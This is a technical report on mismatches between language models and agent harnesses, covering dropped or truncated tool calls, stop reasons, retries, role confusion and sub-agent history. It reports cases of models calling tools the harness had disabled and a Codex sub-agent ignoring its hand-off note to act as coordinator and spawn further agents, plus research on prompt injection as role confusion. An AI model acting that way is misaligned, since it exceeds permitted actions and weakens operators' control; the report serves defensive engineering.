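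The third cause was the identifier that links a call to its result. Kimi's format puts the tool's name inside the identifier, as in `functions.search:2`, and vLLM's parser extracted the name by splitting the identifier at the dot. Sometimes the model wrote `search:2`, which has no dot, so the split failed and the parser discarded the entire call, even though the name and arguments were both there.

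Kimi's developers traced the short form to the conversation history. If a conversation had begun on another system, its history could contain identifiers such as `search:0`, which the model imitated. This rarely affected Moonshot's own customers, because Moonshot's API renames every identifier in the history to the official form before the model reads it. The renaming was in effect an unwritten part of the interface contract, and people who downloaded the weights did not get the software that did it.

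Mistral has a similar rule, but breaking it causes a visible error. According to an older version of vLLM's documentation, Mistral's template requires identifiers of exactly nine digits, shorter than the ones vLLM generates, and raises an exception for anything else. An operator therefore learns of the mismatch as soon as the first such identifier reaches the template.

After Kimi's developers corrected the template, the contributor reran the test. The post reports 1,007 successful calls and 318 validation failures in its table, but 971 and 316 in its text. The table's figures are more reliable because they add up to its total of 1,325 attempted calls. By either count, vLLM had recovered most of the lost calls but was still well short of Moonshot's API, which had no validation errors.

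Some of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the request did not offer. For example, the model might call an image generator that appeared earlier in the conversation but was missing from the current tool list. Moonshot's API prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which uses constrained decoding to block calls to any tool outside the request. vLLM had nothing comparable at the time.

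### Constraints have formats too

vLLM has since added constraints that follow each model's own call format, and according to vLLM's current documentation the switch that controls them is on by default. NVIDIA lists Kimi K2 among the formats that its serving software can constrain in this way. For formats without this support, the software falls back on ordinary parsing and accepts the request all the same, so an operator can't infer from a successful request that a constraint was in force.

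A constraint can also conflict with the parser. *fix: route Kimi forced tools through native parser* (alexeldeib, 2026), a change to vLLM proposed in May 2026, describes such a case. When a harness required Kimi K2.6 to call a tool, vLLM applied its general-purpose constraint, which makes the model write plain JSON. Kimi's parser looks for Kimi's markers, so it might not find the resulting calls.

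The correction also contained an error, because the new constraint allowed no space between the identifier and the marker after it. A reviewer noticed this and asked what the model actually writes. Recorded outputs from K2.6 contained spaces there, which the parser already accepted. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two coding models, reports that even a missing newline or an extra space in the template can significantly degrade a model after deployment.

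The harness can also do without a special call format by presenting its tools as Python functions and letting the model write a short script that calls them. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with JSON calls for 14 models on 309 BFCL tasks. Code did at least as well as JSON for 11 of the models.

Accuracy fell by 20 to 27 percentage points for the other three models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini. They often wrote a backslash followed by the letter n where the script needed a line break, which is correct inside a JSON string but a syntax error between two lines of Python. Writing calls as code therefore replaces one set of conventions with another, though newer models seem to handle the change well.

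Claude Sonnet 5 began to leave out JSON calls when a task required somewhere between 70 and 72 at once, but its scripts still contained all the calls when a task required 100. A better parser would not have helped, because the model had omitted the calls.

### Calls that arrive changed

Nearly all of these failures are lost calls. The evidence for altered calls consists of bug reports and engineers' descriptions, and there is no experiment on the scale of Wang and Sang's.

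*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the largest collection of bug reports. It examines 255 bugs, from four agent projects, that appear only when a model responds in a particular way. In 49 of them, the model's output did not fit the message format that the harness's parser required. Of these, 21 caused a crash, 19 a wrong result with no visible error, 7 an error message and 2 a loop of retries.

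Thirty-nine of the 49 came from LangChain and CrewAI, two frameworks that let developers combine ready-made parsers with a model of their choice. The other ten came from Codex and Gemini CLI, whose makers also develop the models. Chen and colleagues think this smaller number may be because those harnesses and models were developed around similar formats. The collection leaves out reports that attracted little discussion, and silent failures are probably among those most often missing.

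LangChain issue 1358, which has 124 thumbs-up and the most reactions and comments of any issue in the collection, is about a crash. A user connected a conversational agent to flan-t5-xl, an open model from Google, and the model replied with a greeting. LangChain's parser requires an action and an input for that action, so it raised an exception and no tool ran.

CrewAI issue 668 came closer to a wrong action. One agent in CrewAI can put a question to another, called a coworker, and in this case the model left out the coworker's name. CrewAI set the missing name to None, Python's value for "nothing", and ran the tool anyway. The call failed only because later code happened to check how the name began, which requires a string, and the user saw the resulting error.

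How a tool handles a missing argument therefore matters as much as what the parser does. In *L5_tasks_event_planning*, a post on a course forum, a CrewAI user describes a model that labelled its search text "string" instead of "search_query". The search tool required search_query, so the agent received an error that named the missing argument. If the argument had been optional, the search would have run without it.

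Streaming can also garble a call. Serving software often sends output in small pieces while the model is still generating, so that users can see progress. When Poolside connected its models to open-source parsers, it found that they were built for pieces of exactly one token. A piece can contain several tokens, for example when the receiving program falls behind and the server merges pieces. The parsers could then produce invalid calls or silently drop whatever followed a marker in the same piece, which made it look as though the model had misused its markers.

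Poolside found another fault in a parser written for DeepSeek-V3. The parser checked whether the model had finished reasoning by searching the whole prompt for the end-of-reasoning marker. This works with a template that removes old reasoning from the history, but Poolside's template keeps it, so the parser found a marker from an earlier turn and treated the current reasoning as finished. Poolside has since contributed corrected parsers to vLLM.

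### Which failures could do harm

When the parser misses every call in an output, the agent usually just stops, which is often harmless. Most of the measured cases are of this kind, including all of the Coder model's missing calls and most of Kimi's.

Losing only some of the calls is more dangerous, as in the earlier example of a deletion that runs without its backup. The lost call can also be one meant to run afterwards. Red Hat describes parsers that take the first call in an output and drop the others. Wang and Sang's training software was limited to one call per output, which left 68 accepted calls unexecuted. Suppose one output contains calls to make a private folder public, download a file from it through a web link, and make the folder private again. A parser that keeps only the first call leaves the folder public. The model could notice this on the next turn if the harness returns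 a result for each call and the model checks them.

An empty argument can cause harm if the tool responds by acting on everything. Suppose a tool deletes the records that match a filter, or all records if there is no filter. The model writes the filter under "parameters", but the parser looks under "arguments" and finds none. The resulting call is valid, the harness permits it, and the deleted records can't be recovered without a backup. None of the reports above describes such a case, but Red Hat's account of mismatched labels includes every element except the dangerous tool. With the same mismatch, a tool that requires a filter and has no default would return an error instead.

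Reasoning text is a further risk because it may contain actions the model considered and rejected. A model might draft a command to delete a folder, then reject it because the folder is still in use. If the parser treats the reasoning as finished too early, the draft could reach the code that looks for tool calls. Red Hat says parsers sometimes take arguments from the reasoning instead of the call. It gives no examples, and Poolside does not report that its own fault ever had this effect, so the risk is plausible but undocumented.

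In some recorded cases, a model made tool calls that the harness had ruled out. The responses that alexeldeib published include three from a hosted copy of Kimi K2.6 where the request set the tool choice to "none", which, according to vLLM, means that the reply contains no tool calls. All three replies contained one, and their stop reason was a tool call. In this mode, vLLM leaves the tool descriptions in the prompt unless the operator removes them with a separate option, so the model may still see tools that it isn't supposed to use.

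The tool in those tests only looked up the weather. But a harness might use the same setting to get a plan before allowing any changes, and a basic loop that checks only the stop reason would carry out the plan's first step immediately. A similar problem arises when the model calls a tool that was missing from the request. The call fails if the harness looks up the name in the list it sent, but if it looks in a register of all its tools, it may run one it had withdrawn.

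A more tolerant parser would recover many lost calls but also make some of these errors more likely. Wang and Sang's JSON extractor found usable calls in 97 of the 100 stored responses, but they do not present it as a safe parser for general use. A model may write JSON for reasons other than making a call. If a user asks how to delete a folder through an API and the model answers with an example, a parser that accepts any JSON object with a known tool name could pass the example on as a call, and the harness would delete the folder.

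## Stop conditions: acting on an unfinished message, or stopping too early

A harness can parse every call correctly and still act at the wrong time. After each output, it has to determine whether the model has finished, based on the stop reason, whether the output contains a tool call, or both. It may run an incomplete command if it treats an unfinished output as finished, and it abandons the task partway if it treats a progress report as the final answer.

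### Stop reasons compared

The main APIs use different categories for how a response can end. OpenAI's *Chat* lists five stop reasons for the older Chat Completions API, one of them deprecated. The newer Responses API marks each response as complete or incomplete and gives a reason if it is incomplete. Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, lists nineteen stop-reason values for the Gemini models, most of them for blocked content or failed images.

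| Ending | Claude | OpenAI Chat Completions | OpenAI Responses | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished answer | `end_turn` | `stop` | Status "completed" | `stop` |
| Tool call | `tool_use` | `tool_calls` | A function-call item with its own status | No separate value |
| Length limit | `max_tokens` | `length` | Incomplete: `max_output_tokens` | `maxTokens` |
| Paused | `pause_turn` | No separate value | No separate value | No separate value |
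| Refused or filtered | `refusal` | `content_filter`, or text in a refusal field | Incomplete: `content_filter`, or refusal text | `safety` and several others |
| Context full | `model_context_window_exceeded` | No separate value | No separate value | No separate value |

Chat Completions and Gemini also return the same finish reason whether the model finished its answer or produced a stop phrase that the developer chose. A harness that relies on stop phrases can't use the finish reason to determine whether the model was done.

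Gemini has stop reasons for a malformed call and for a call made when the request enabled no tools, so a harness can detect some mismatches that produce no error elsewhere. But Gemini has no separate stop reason for an ordinary call. In *Open AI API Compatibility*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user who reached Gemini through an interface modelled on OpenAI's reports that tool calls always arrived with the reason "stop". The interface apparently passed on Gemini's convention to harnesses written for OpenAI's. A loop that runs tools only when the reason is "tool_calls" treats such an output as the final answer and drops the call.

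OpenAI's own models also sometimes returned tool calls with a finish reason of "stop". Users in *Function call with finish_reason of stop* reported this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o when the request required a tool call. One user posted a workaround that treats "stop" and "length" as the end only if the output contains no calls. This recovers the mislabelled calls, but it also appears to let through calls from output cut off at the length limit.

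### Translating many labels into few

A harness that supports several APIs usually translates their labels into its own set. If it translates two labels that require different next steps into the same label, it loses the information it needs to choose between those steps.

LangChain4j's *Enum Class FinishReason*, from a Java library for building on language models, has five values: a finished answer, the length limit, a tool call, filtered content and "other". Three of Claude's labels have no obvious home there, and each needs different handling:

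- After a pause, the harness should send Claude's output back unchanged, with no user message after it. Pauses occur when Anthropic's own tools, such as web search, reach a limit of ten rounds by default. A harness that translates the pause as a finished answer returns half-done research to the user.
- A full context window also means truncated output. A harness that files it under the length limit may raise the limit and try again, which can't create more room.
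- A refusal arrives as a normal, successful response. Anthropic advises retrying on another of its models, whereas a harness that sees only a finished answer moves on.

Some translations also lose information about why the model stopped. Docs.rs' *Enum StopReason* documents a client for the Rust programming language that has no value for a full context window. The client turns any label it does not recognise into "Other" and discards the original text, so the harness can't look up what happened. Vercel's AI SDK, a library that connects applications to many companies' models, has six values for stop reasons. According to *Does finishReason "stop" always send for streamText?*, "other" is also its fallback when a provider gives no reason.

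Frameworks can use a larger set of stop reasons. Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, has separate values for a pause, a refusal and a full context window. It also has values for the loop's own limits, such as a maximum number of turns, so a developer can tell whether the model stopped or the harness stopped it.

Even the full set of stop reasons can fail to distinguish cases that matter. Claude can request a web search, which Anthropic runs, and a shell command, which the harness runs, in the same output. The API then returns the ordinary stop reason for a tool call before it has run the search, and the only sign that the search is pending is its missing result. A harness that replies with only the command's result will behave correctly even if it doesn't check for the pending search. If it adds its own text, the API rejects the request with an error, so the mismatch isn't silent.

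### How a truncated call becomes a valid one

Suppose a harness offers a tool called run_command, and the model is about to delete a folder of old build files:

```json
{"command": "rm -rf /home/ana/project/build/old"}
```

The output reaches its length limit in the middle of the path, and the harness receives this:

```text
{"command": "rm -rf /home/ana/project
```

A JSON object ends with the brace that matches its first one, so an object cut off before that brace is never valid JSON. A strict parser reports an error, and nothing runs.

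The danger comes from a component that completes the call. Many harnesses include a repair routine, because models do sometimes forget a bracket or a quotation mark. Here the routine finds an open string inside an open object, and closes both:

```json
{"command": "rm -rf /home/ana/project"}
```

This is valid JSON and satisfies the schema, which requires only a string called "command". It also satisfies a permission rule that allows deletions anywhere under Ana's home directory. The shell deletes the whole project and reports success.

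The intended path has 27 characters, so there are 26 places to cut it. Nine of them leave the name of a parent directory, with or without a final slash, though this is not a probability because real cuts fall between tokens. Most of the other cuts leave a path that doesn't exist. That is safer but still misleading, because `rm -f` reports no error when a file is missing, so the model would receive a result indicating that its deletion had succeeded. A cut can also fall between two commands. If the model writes `rm -rf site && mv site_new site` and the output ends after the first "site", the repaired call deletes the website without moving the new one into place.

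Length limits mostly cut off long outputs, and shell commands are short, so this accident should be much rarer than a half-written file. But a model that reasons at length before calling a tool can still reach the limit just as it starts writing a short command.

The stop reason ought to prevent this, because the harness can use it to detect that the output reached its limit and discard the last call. The accident can happen only if the harness ignores the stop reason or the stop reason is wrong.

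### Repair and refusal in practice

In March 2026, the maintainers of Qwen Code, Alibaba's command-line coding agent, accepted pull request 2021, a code change to detect truncated tool calls. The pull request, *fix: detect and protect against truncated tool call output* (sundapeng, 2026), reports that some providers, including Alibaba's own DashScope, labelled truncated output "stop" instead of "length", so the harness's check for the length limit never fired. A repair library then closed the broken JSON, and the file-writing tool saved an incomplete file without a warning. In other cases the call failed validation, but the error didn't mention truncation, so the model repeatedly sent the same oversized file.

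The change makes the parser track open brackets and quotation marks. If the output ends while one is still open, the harness marks the calls in that output as truncated, overriding whatever label the provider sent. It then refuses to write or edit files and advises the model to split the content.

The refusal covers only the tools that edit files because, according to sundapeng, other tools "fail safely at worst". That is plausible for a tool that reads files, but the deletion above is a counterexample for a shell tool. The change would not stop a repaired shell command from running, although a user who has to approve each command might notice it. No one in the discussion describes this happening.

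DashScope may not be alone in mislabelling. *Empty incomplete_details from GPT-5 with max_output_tokens*, a user's post on OpenAI's forum, describes a request with a 200-token limit that returned a cut-off answer. The API marked the answer as complete and gave no reason for the cut-off. This is one report about a plain text answer, but a harness would check the same field before running a tool.

BitFun, another open-source agent, made nearly the opposite choice in pull request 643, which its maintainers accepted in May 2026. Its research agent kept hitting the length limit while writing long files, receiving an error about invalid JSON, and starting over. *feat(ai-adapters,agentic): recover Write tool args truncated by max_tokens* (nonoqing, 2026) added a routine that closes the open string and brackets, but only for tools that write whole files. The harness then saves the partial file and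 tells the model to continue from there in another call. The routine does not attempt a repair if the cut comes straight after a comma or a colon, because that would require making up the missing content.

| Truncated call | Qwen Code | BitFun |
|---|---|---|
| Write a whole file | Refuses and suggests smaller pieces | Saves the part that arrived and asks for the rest |
| Edit part of a file | Refuses | Refuses |
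| Run a shell command | No special refusal | Refuses |

nonoqing gives the reason for the last two rows in BitFun's column: executing a partial shell command, or a replacement whose search text is incomplete, is unsafe. This fits the possible harm better than Qwen Code's rule does. A partial new file is easy to notice and to finish, especially when the model has received a warning. BitFun's repair is riskier when the file already exists, because half of the new version then replaces all of the old one. If the model never sends the rest, the old second half is gone. A harness that fails closed would refuse every truncated call that changes something, and pay for it with some repeated work.

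A pull request in ms-agent, an agent framework from the ModelScope project, shows how fixing one interface mismatch can expose another. When an output reached its limit, ms-agent added the partial message to the history and asked the model to continue. If that message contained a tool call, the history now held a call without a result, and providers such as DeepSeek rejected it. Pull request 916, *fix(llm): don't continue generation while dangling tool_calls are present* (wustwyh, 2026), proposed in June 2026, hands such messages to the normal loop, which makes the history valid again by executing the pending calls before it queries the model. But the description mentions no check that the calls are complete, so what happens to a cut-off call depends on how strictly later code parses it.

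### Running a tool before the output has ended

Serving software that streams its output sends the stop reason last. In Anthropic's API, the field is empty at the start of the stream and is filled in near the end. A harness that starts a tool as soon as its arguments seem complete therefore acts before the stop reason can show how the output ended.

Until March 2026, Vercel's AI SDK could act on an unfinished tool call. In pull request 13137, *fix(security): prevent streaming tool calls from finalizing on parsable partial JSON*, gr2m (2026) explains that the code for five providers treated a call as complete once the text received so far was valid JSON. gr2m warns that a call could lose arguments this way, including ones that matter for safety, and gives the example of a search for "test" with a limit of 10 that loses its limit.

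The example doesn't work because an object that is valid JSON at the halfway point must already have its closing brace, which would put the limit after the end of the object. The project's test feeds in `{"query": "test"}, "limit": 10}`, which is not valid JSON as a whole. A reviewer responded to the comment above the test that "this argument is not correct". The pull request does not show that a well-formed call could lose an argument. The fix is still useful because the SDK now waits for the stream to end before it completes a call.

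Waiting helps only if the harness then checks the stop reason. The release notes in NewReleases' *github vercel/ai ai@7.0.70* describe a later change that prevents the SDK from running tools automatically after an "unsafe finish reason". They do not list which reasons are unsafe, but the length limit and filtered content are the obvious candidates.

This second change matters even when every argument is intact, because a length limit can cut off the last of several calls. The effect is the same as when a parser drops that call, as in the earlier example of the folder left public.

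Some APIs report whether each tool call is complete. In the Responses API, OpenAI gives every function call a status of "in progress", "completed" or "incomplete". Anthropic's stream sends an event at the end of each block, which is why sundapeng left Qwen Code's Anthropic path unchanged, but the event only protects a harness that waits for it. Anthropic's guide covers truncated responses that end in an incomplete tool call, and Anthropic advises developers to retry those requests with a higher limit.

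### Turns that end too early

Stopping too early usually results from the rule, described in Bolin's account of Codex, that an output without a tool call ends the turn. The rule works as long as the model omits a tool call only when it has finished.

Featherless' *FinishReason*, from the documentation of a library of agent loops, warns against treating the absence of tool calls as "done", because truncated and filtered answers have no calls either. Yet the library's own loop decides whether to continue by checking for tool calls, on the grounds that this agrees in practice with checking the stop reason. It records the stop reason so that a developer can see afterwards what went wrong.

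A model and its harness don't always agree on when a turn is over. In August 2025, a Cursor user reported in *GPT 5 responds with report back when done* that GPT-5 answered larger requests by saying it had started and would report back when done, and then the thread ended. The user suspected that the model was relying on a feature of OpenAI's own interface that Cursor lacked. If so, this was a contract mismatch in the strict sense. *GPT5 bug after several requests stops working properly* describes about a hundred further requests in a chat where the model changed a line, wrote that it was continuing, and stopped. Only starting a new chat helped. That user blamed a change on the server, since the same version of Cursor had worked before. Neither report includes the raw output, so the model itself may simply have failed.

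In OpenAI's Responses API, models can now mark this difference with a "phase" field on an assistant message, set to "commentary" for an interim update or "final_answer" for the completed answer. OpenAI's *Model guidance* tells developers who manage the conversation history themselves to send each value back unchanged. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, warns that losing the field can significantly degrade performance and make models stop early on long tasks. It adds that Chat Completions can't carry the field, because a response there holds only one message. A harness built on that older API therefore can't see whether a newer model marked a message as interim or final.

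Neither company explains why a missing field would make a model stop. Without the field, earlier progress reports may look like final answers, which the model then imitates by stopping. Anthropic describes a similar effect in Claude. If a harness adds its own text after every tool result, the history shows a user speaking each time a tool has run. Claude follows that pattern by ending its turn after a tool result, sometimes with an empty reply of two or three tokens.

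### Empty replies

An empty reply with a normal stop reason is harder to interpret than an error, since the work may be finished, half finished or not started. In a case from June 2026, Gemini 3.5 Flash was asked to find a town's birth rate. It called a tool that located the right statistic, then ended the stream with a normal stop reason and no text before looking up the figure. According to *Gemini 3.5 Flash with streamGenerateContent + automatic function calling stops* (2026), the older Gemini 2.5 Flash handled the same task correctly. Google reproduced the fault in its Python library and advised developers to avoid streaming until it had a fix.

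Tunguz (2026) saw the same symptom with Kimi K2.5 running on the hosting service Fireworks. The model completed all its tool calls, then returned empty text with the reason "stop". The harness displayed the empty text, so successful tasks looked like failures.

Such endings can be so rare that a quick test may miss them. In *Gemini 3.0 Pro preview with empty response.text*, a user who ran Gemini 3 Pro five times on each of 100 videos reports that 5 of the 500 requests stopped normally with some reasoning but no answer. At that rate, a developer who tried 20 requests would have about an 82 percent chance of seeing no failure.

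The developers of dotCMS, a content management system, used GPT-5.5 to review proposed code automatically, and about 43 percent of recent reviews failed. *fix(codex-executor): handle response.incomplete + raise output-token budget* (sfreudenthaler, 2026) traces this to a 2,048-token limit that covered both the model's reasoning and its answer. GPT-5.5 sometimes used all of it on reasoning and returned nothing.

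The API labelled these responses as incomplete, and dotCMS's program posted a failure notice for each one. The code went unreviewed, but no one was falsely told it was clean. If the harness had treated an empty review as "no problems found", the same limit would have caused a safety problem.

### Retrying without acting twice

When a turn ends badly, the natural response is to retry, but the agent may then repeat an action it has already taken. Let *p* be the probability that the action has already happened, *D* the harm from doing it twice and *M* the harm from not doing it at all. A retry is worthwhile if *pD* < (1 − *p*)*M*. For reading a file, *D* is practically zero, so the harness can always retry. For a payment where a double charge is as bad as a missed one, it should retry only if the payment has probably not gone through.

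The harness often doesn't need to guess *p*. In the Kimi and Gemini cases, the tools had already run and their results were recorded. Only the model's reply was missing, so the harness just needed to repeat its request to the model.

ConnectOnion's *The tool finished but the turn did not* (2026) describes a recovery procedure built on this distinction. In a test, Claude Code finished a project on behalf of a parent agent and returned the result. The parent's next request to its own model never came back, so the turn had no outcome even though the files were correct. The harness now puts a time limit on each such request. After the first timeout, it abandons only that request and asks the model once more for a short answer based on the recorded tool results. After a second timeout, it ends the turn with an explicit error.

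The history that the model reads also has to record interruptions. Codex used to leave them out, so after a user interrupted a turn, the model could resume the old work on the next turn and repeat actions, such as opening the same pull request twice. The change *fix: prevent repeating interrupted turns* adds a hidden message that marks the turn as aborted. This prevents the model from treating the interrupted work as pending, but the message doesn't identify which actions had already taken effect.

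Retrying a truncated call can repeat other actions. The truncated call never ran, but other calls in the same output may have, particularly in a harness that starts tools while the output is still arriving. If that harness discards the whole output and repeats the request, the model will probably write those calls again. To avoid running them twice, the harness needs to record their results before retrying, or hold back every call until the output has ended.

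When Claude returns an empty reply, Anthropic advises against resending the same history, because the model has already marked its turn complete. As a last resort, it suggests adding a new user message such as "Please continue". If the task was already finished, that message can prompt the model to take further actions, so the safest version would ask only for a report on the work so far.

OpenAI recommends that tool descriptions state a tool's side effects and whether it is safe to retry. This helps the model choose well, but a harness that retries automatically does not use the description, so the same information also has to be in a form that the harness's code can check.

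## System prompts and message history: when the model misreads who is speaking

The harness sends the model messages, and the model has to work out who wrote each one and how much weight to give it. The model may interpret a rule, a reminder or a copied conversation differently from how the harness's developer intended. These mismatches are harder to establish than a lost tool call, because no log shows how the model interpreted a message. The evidence comes from controlled experiments, measurements inside open-weight models and bug reports.

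### How a model tells speakers apart

Many chat formats, including Qwen3's, open each message with a control token and an ordinary word that names the role. Typing the name of a control token doesn't produce one, because the tokenizer converts message content into ordinary tokens. A model could therefore always identify the speaker from the word after the latest control token. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2026) notes that even a two-layer network could do this.

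But training doesn't force a model to learn that rule. Users' messages usually sound like users and tool results usually look like data, so guessing from style works almost as well. When Edelman and colleagues asked models whether a snippet came from a tool, different models relied on different cues. Gemini 3.6 Flash was rarely fooled by misleading style, but it was fooled by text that resembled a message boundary. GPT-5.4 was more prone to being misled by style.

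In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from a model's internal activity which role's tags surrounded a piece of text. In a conversation about gardening, the probe rated gpt-oss-20b's reasoning as 85 percent likely, on average, to be reasoning. The figure was 83 percent after they removed all the tags, and 85 percent when they wrapped the whole conversation in user tags. Ye and colleagues conclude that style overrides the label. Edelman and colleagues' results fit a more modest conclusion, that models use both style and labels, to varying degrees.

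### The same rule in different models

The operator is the company or developer that deploys an agent, and it usually puts its rules in a system message at the start. Many harness developers assume that these rules outrank whatever comes later. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested this assumption on 14 open-weight models with 1,080 scenarios. Each scenario contained short, conflicting instructions, such as different ways to capitalise the same field names. The wording stayed fixed while the position, role and label of each instruction changed, and a program scored almost 1.9 million replies.

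| | Qwen3 | Qwen3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message that carries the operator's rule | System | System | Developer |
| Operator message later in the conversation | Accepted | Template rejects it | Accepted |
| Operator's rule, sent first, beats a later instruction | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63–76% |
| Later of two other instructions wins | 69–89% | 60–81% | 51–58% |

The ranges cover different model sizes and, for Qwen, runs with reasoning on and off. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank system over developer over user messages, so a harness that relies on this order follows a published convention, even if the model often departs from it. The Qwen3 models mostly follow the latest instruction, regularly enough that this looks like a convention of their own. If a developer tests a rule on gpt-oss and then switches to Qwen3, the rule may lose most of its effect without any visible error. When the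 models followed one of two conflicting instructions, they mentioned the conflict in at most 3 percent of replies.

These percentages leave out replies that followed neither instruction. When Laddha and colleagues include them, gpt-oss-20b follows the operator's rule only 35 percent of the time and gpt-oss-120b only 51 percent, partly because those models often took no action. The two families differ in format as well as training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

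An explicit prohibition may hold much better than a preference about capital letters. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven newer models a standing rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later a request that would break it. Each model was tested 27 times with the rule still in view, and none broke it. One of the seven was Qwen3.6-27B, so a model that tends to follow later instructions doesn't necessarily ignore every earlier rule.

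### Models without a system role

Some formats, including those of Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, have no system role. Gemma 2's template raises an error if the harness sends a system message. Gemma 3's template instead moves the text to the start of the first user message, so the harness receives no error and the model has no role marker that separates the operator's words from the user's.

This doesn't necessarily make the rule weaker. Laddha and colleagues did not test Gemma, but the models in their experiments followed the first of two conflicting lines within one message 72 to 95 percent of the time. Gemma might likewise favor an operator's rule at the top of the user's message. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model they tested followed the operator's line less often, by 6 to 49 percentage points, when it was in a real system or developer message than when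 it was labelled text in a user message. One possible reason is that the templates put the tool descriptions in the same turn as the system message, so the role was not the only thing that changed.

The model can no longer reliably tell whether an instruction comes from the operator. If a rule says that only the operator may approve a payment, a user who writes "the operator approves" produces text in the same message role as the rule.

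### Conventions that only the harness defines

Harnesses also add their own markers, such as tags around a reminder or a heading that marks a new role. The chat template treats these as ordinary text. A model trained with the harness may have learned what they mean, but any other model has to infer it from the wording.

Under the *root agent prompt* in a copy of the Codex repository, the main agent's instructions apply until it sees the heading "You are a Subagent". A sub-agent that inherits the main agent's history may see both sets of instructions. In that case, according to the prompt, the sub-agent's instructions give "local role guidance" while the main agent's remain the governing rules. The main agent's instructions include coordinating sub-agents, and a model could reasonably conclude that it should still do so, because the prompt doesn't specify which earlier duties have lapsed.

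Laddha and colleagues measured how well models follow an invented convention when the prompt explains it clearly. They numbered conflicting instructions and told the model that the lower number takes priority. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3.5-122B followed this rule in 95 percent of the replies that chose an instruction. Qwen3-0.6B followed it in 53 percent. A harness can therefore use the prompt to teach a capable model a new convention, but the same explanation may do little for a small model. Even the larger models didn't follow the convention reliably enough to protect a rule that must never be broken.

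### Codex issue 13491

Codex can divide a job among sub-agents, each of which runs its own loop. In issue 13491, one of the bug reports that Chen and colleagues collected, the main agent started a sub-agent with the `fork_context` option. The harness copied the main agent's history into the sub-agent's and added a hand-off note with an instruction to treat the next user message as the sub-agent's own task.

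The sub-agent ignored the note. It treated the copied history as its own instructions, acted as a second coordinator and tried to start more sub-agents. Each of these could have inherited a similar history and done the same.

The harness treated the copied messages as background, but the usual chat formats have no role for another agent's history. If the harness copied the messages with their roles unchanged, the main agent's messages were still labeled "assistant", which marks a model's own earlier output. According to those labels, the sub-agent itself had received the user's original request and decided to delegate, and only the hand-off note contradicted this.

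The copied request may have made the error more likely. OpenAI's guide to sub-agents says that Codex starts a new agent only when the user explicitly asks for one. A sub-agent that mistakes the main agent's history for its own may find such a request there.

Chen and colleagues classify the case as a model that failed to follow its instructions. This is fair, since the note did state the sub-agent's task. The case is a contract mismatch only if the model treated the copied assistant messages as its own, which a bug report can't establish. A better test would keep the model and the note fixed and vary whether the copied history appears as assistant messages or as a quoted transcript.

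Codex's developers later changed what sub-agents receive at the start. In *Add MultiAgentV2 root and subagent context hints*, jif-oai explains that a sub-agent could inherit guidance written for the main agent and see "stale or conflicting developer guidance". The change gives main agents and sub-agents separate hints, each in its own developer message. This removes one source of confusion, but a sub-agent can still inherit the conversation. A user reports in *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context* that the newer version passes on the conversation by default, except for items such as reasoning and tool calls. The user had counted about 120 sub-agents in a single thread.

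OpenAI's guide also describes a limit on nesting, set to one level by default, and warns that raising it can lead to repeated delegation. The harness can enforce this limit regardless of how the model interprets the note, but the limit doesn't prevent a sub-agent from doing the main agent's work itself.

A sub-agent that inherits the main agent's conversation could act unsafely if the history contains a permission. Suppose a user has told the main agent to publish a new version once all checks pass, and the main agent starts a sub-agent to check the spelling. The sub-agent may take the permission as its own and publish when the spelling is correct. Starting it with an empty history avoids this, but also removes any prohibition the user has stated, such as an instruction to leave the billing folder alone. The hand-off note would then have to repeat every restriction that still applies.

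### Reasoning that the model may need again

A model's earlier reasoning is also part of its history, and formats differ in when they return it to the model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash keeps earlier reasoning only when the conversation involves tool calls, while Qwen3.8-Flash can also keep it in ordinary conversation, according to *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026). MiniMax-M2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company MiniMax, is designed to receive its complete earlier output, including all reasoning. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the developer's own report, describes this as the key design decision that lets the model alternate between reasoning and tool calls. A harness that removes old reasoning from every model's history would break M2's convention, probably without causing an error.

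Keeping the reasoning improved results in some tests. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found that this raised reasoning models' scores by about 2 to 5 percent on BFCL's multi-turn tasks. *DeepTool* (2026) compared two variants of one tool-using system, and the variant that kept its reasoning did better on all seven benchmarks.

But *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) found the opposite on 80 office, coding, security and web tasks. Deleting all past reasoning raised the average score from 63 to 72 out of 100 and cut the input by more than 60 percent. Most of the gain came from one of the four task groups. In *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*, keeping Qwen3.8-Flash's reasoning between conversational turns lowered the average result on three of four measures.

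These studies used different models and tasks, so they don't support one setting for every agent. Developers should use the message format the model was trained on and test any departure from it. The studies also measured task success, not unsafe actions, but lost reasoning could plausibly cause unsafe actions too. For example, a model might work out that a folder is still in use and decide to keep it. If it loses that reasoning after the next tool call, it could delete the folder.

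### Task state lost in a summary

When a history approaches the model's context limit, many harnesses ask a model to summarise it and continue from the summary, a process called compaction. In Codex issue 5957, also in Chen and colleagues' collection, an agent had edited several files in a Java project when Codex compacted its history. The summary left out the edits. Instead of continuing, the agent wrote a new plan and waited for the user, with no warning that anything was missing.

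The harness presented the summary as a sufficient account of the work, and the model evidently relied on it. The files still contained the edits, so the agent could have recovered by inspecting them. A user in *Automatic compaction does not trigger task-state recovery* recommends a standing instruction to check the changed files and reconstruct the task's state. The user advises against tying it to compaction, because the agent may not recognise that compaction has occurred. It is safer to have the agent check whenever its context seems incomplete.

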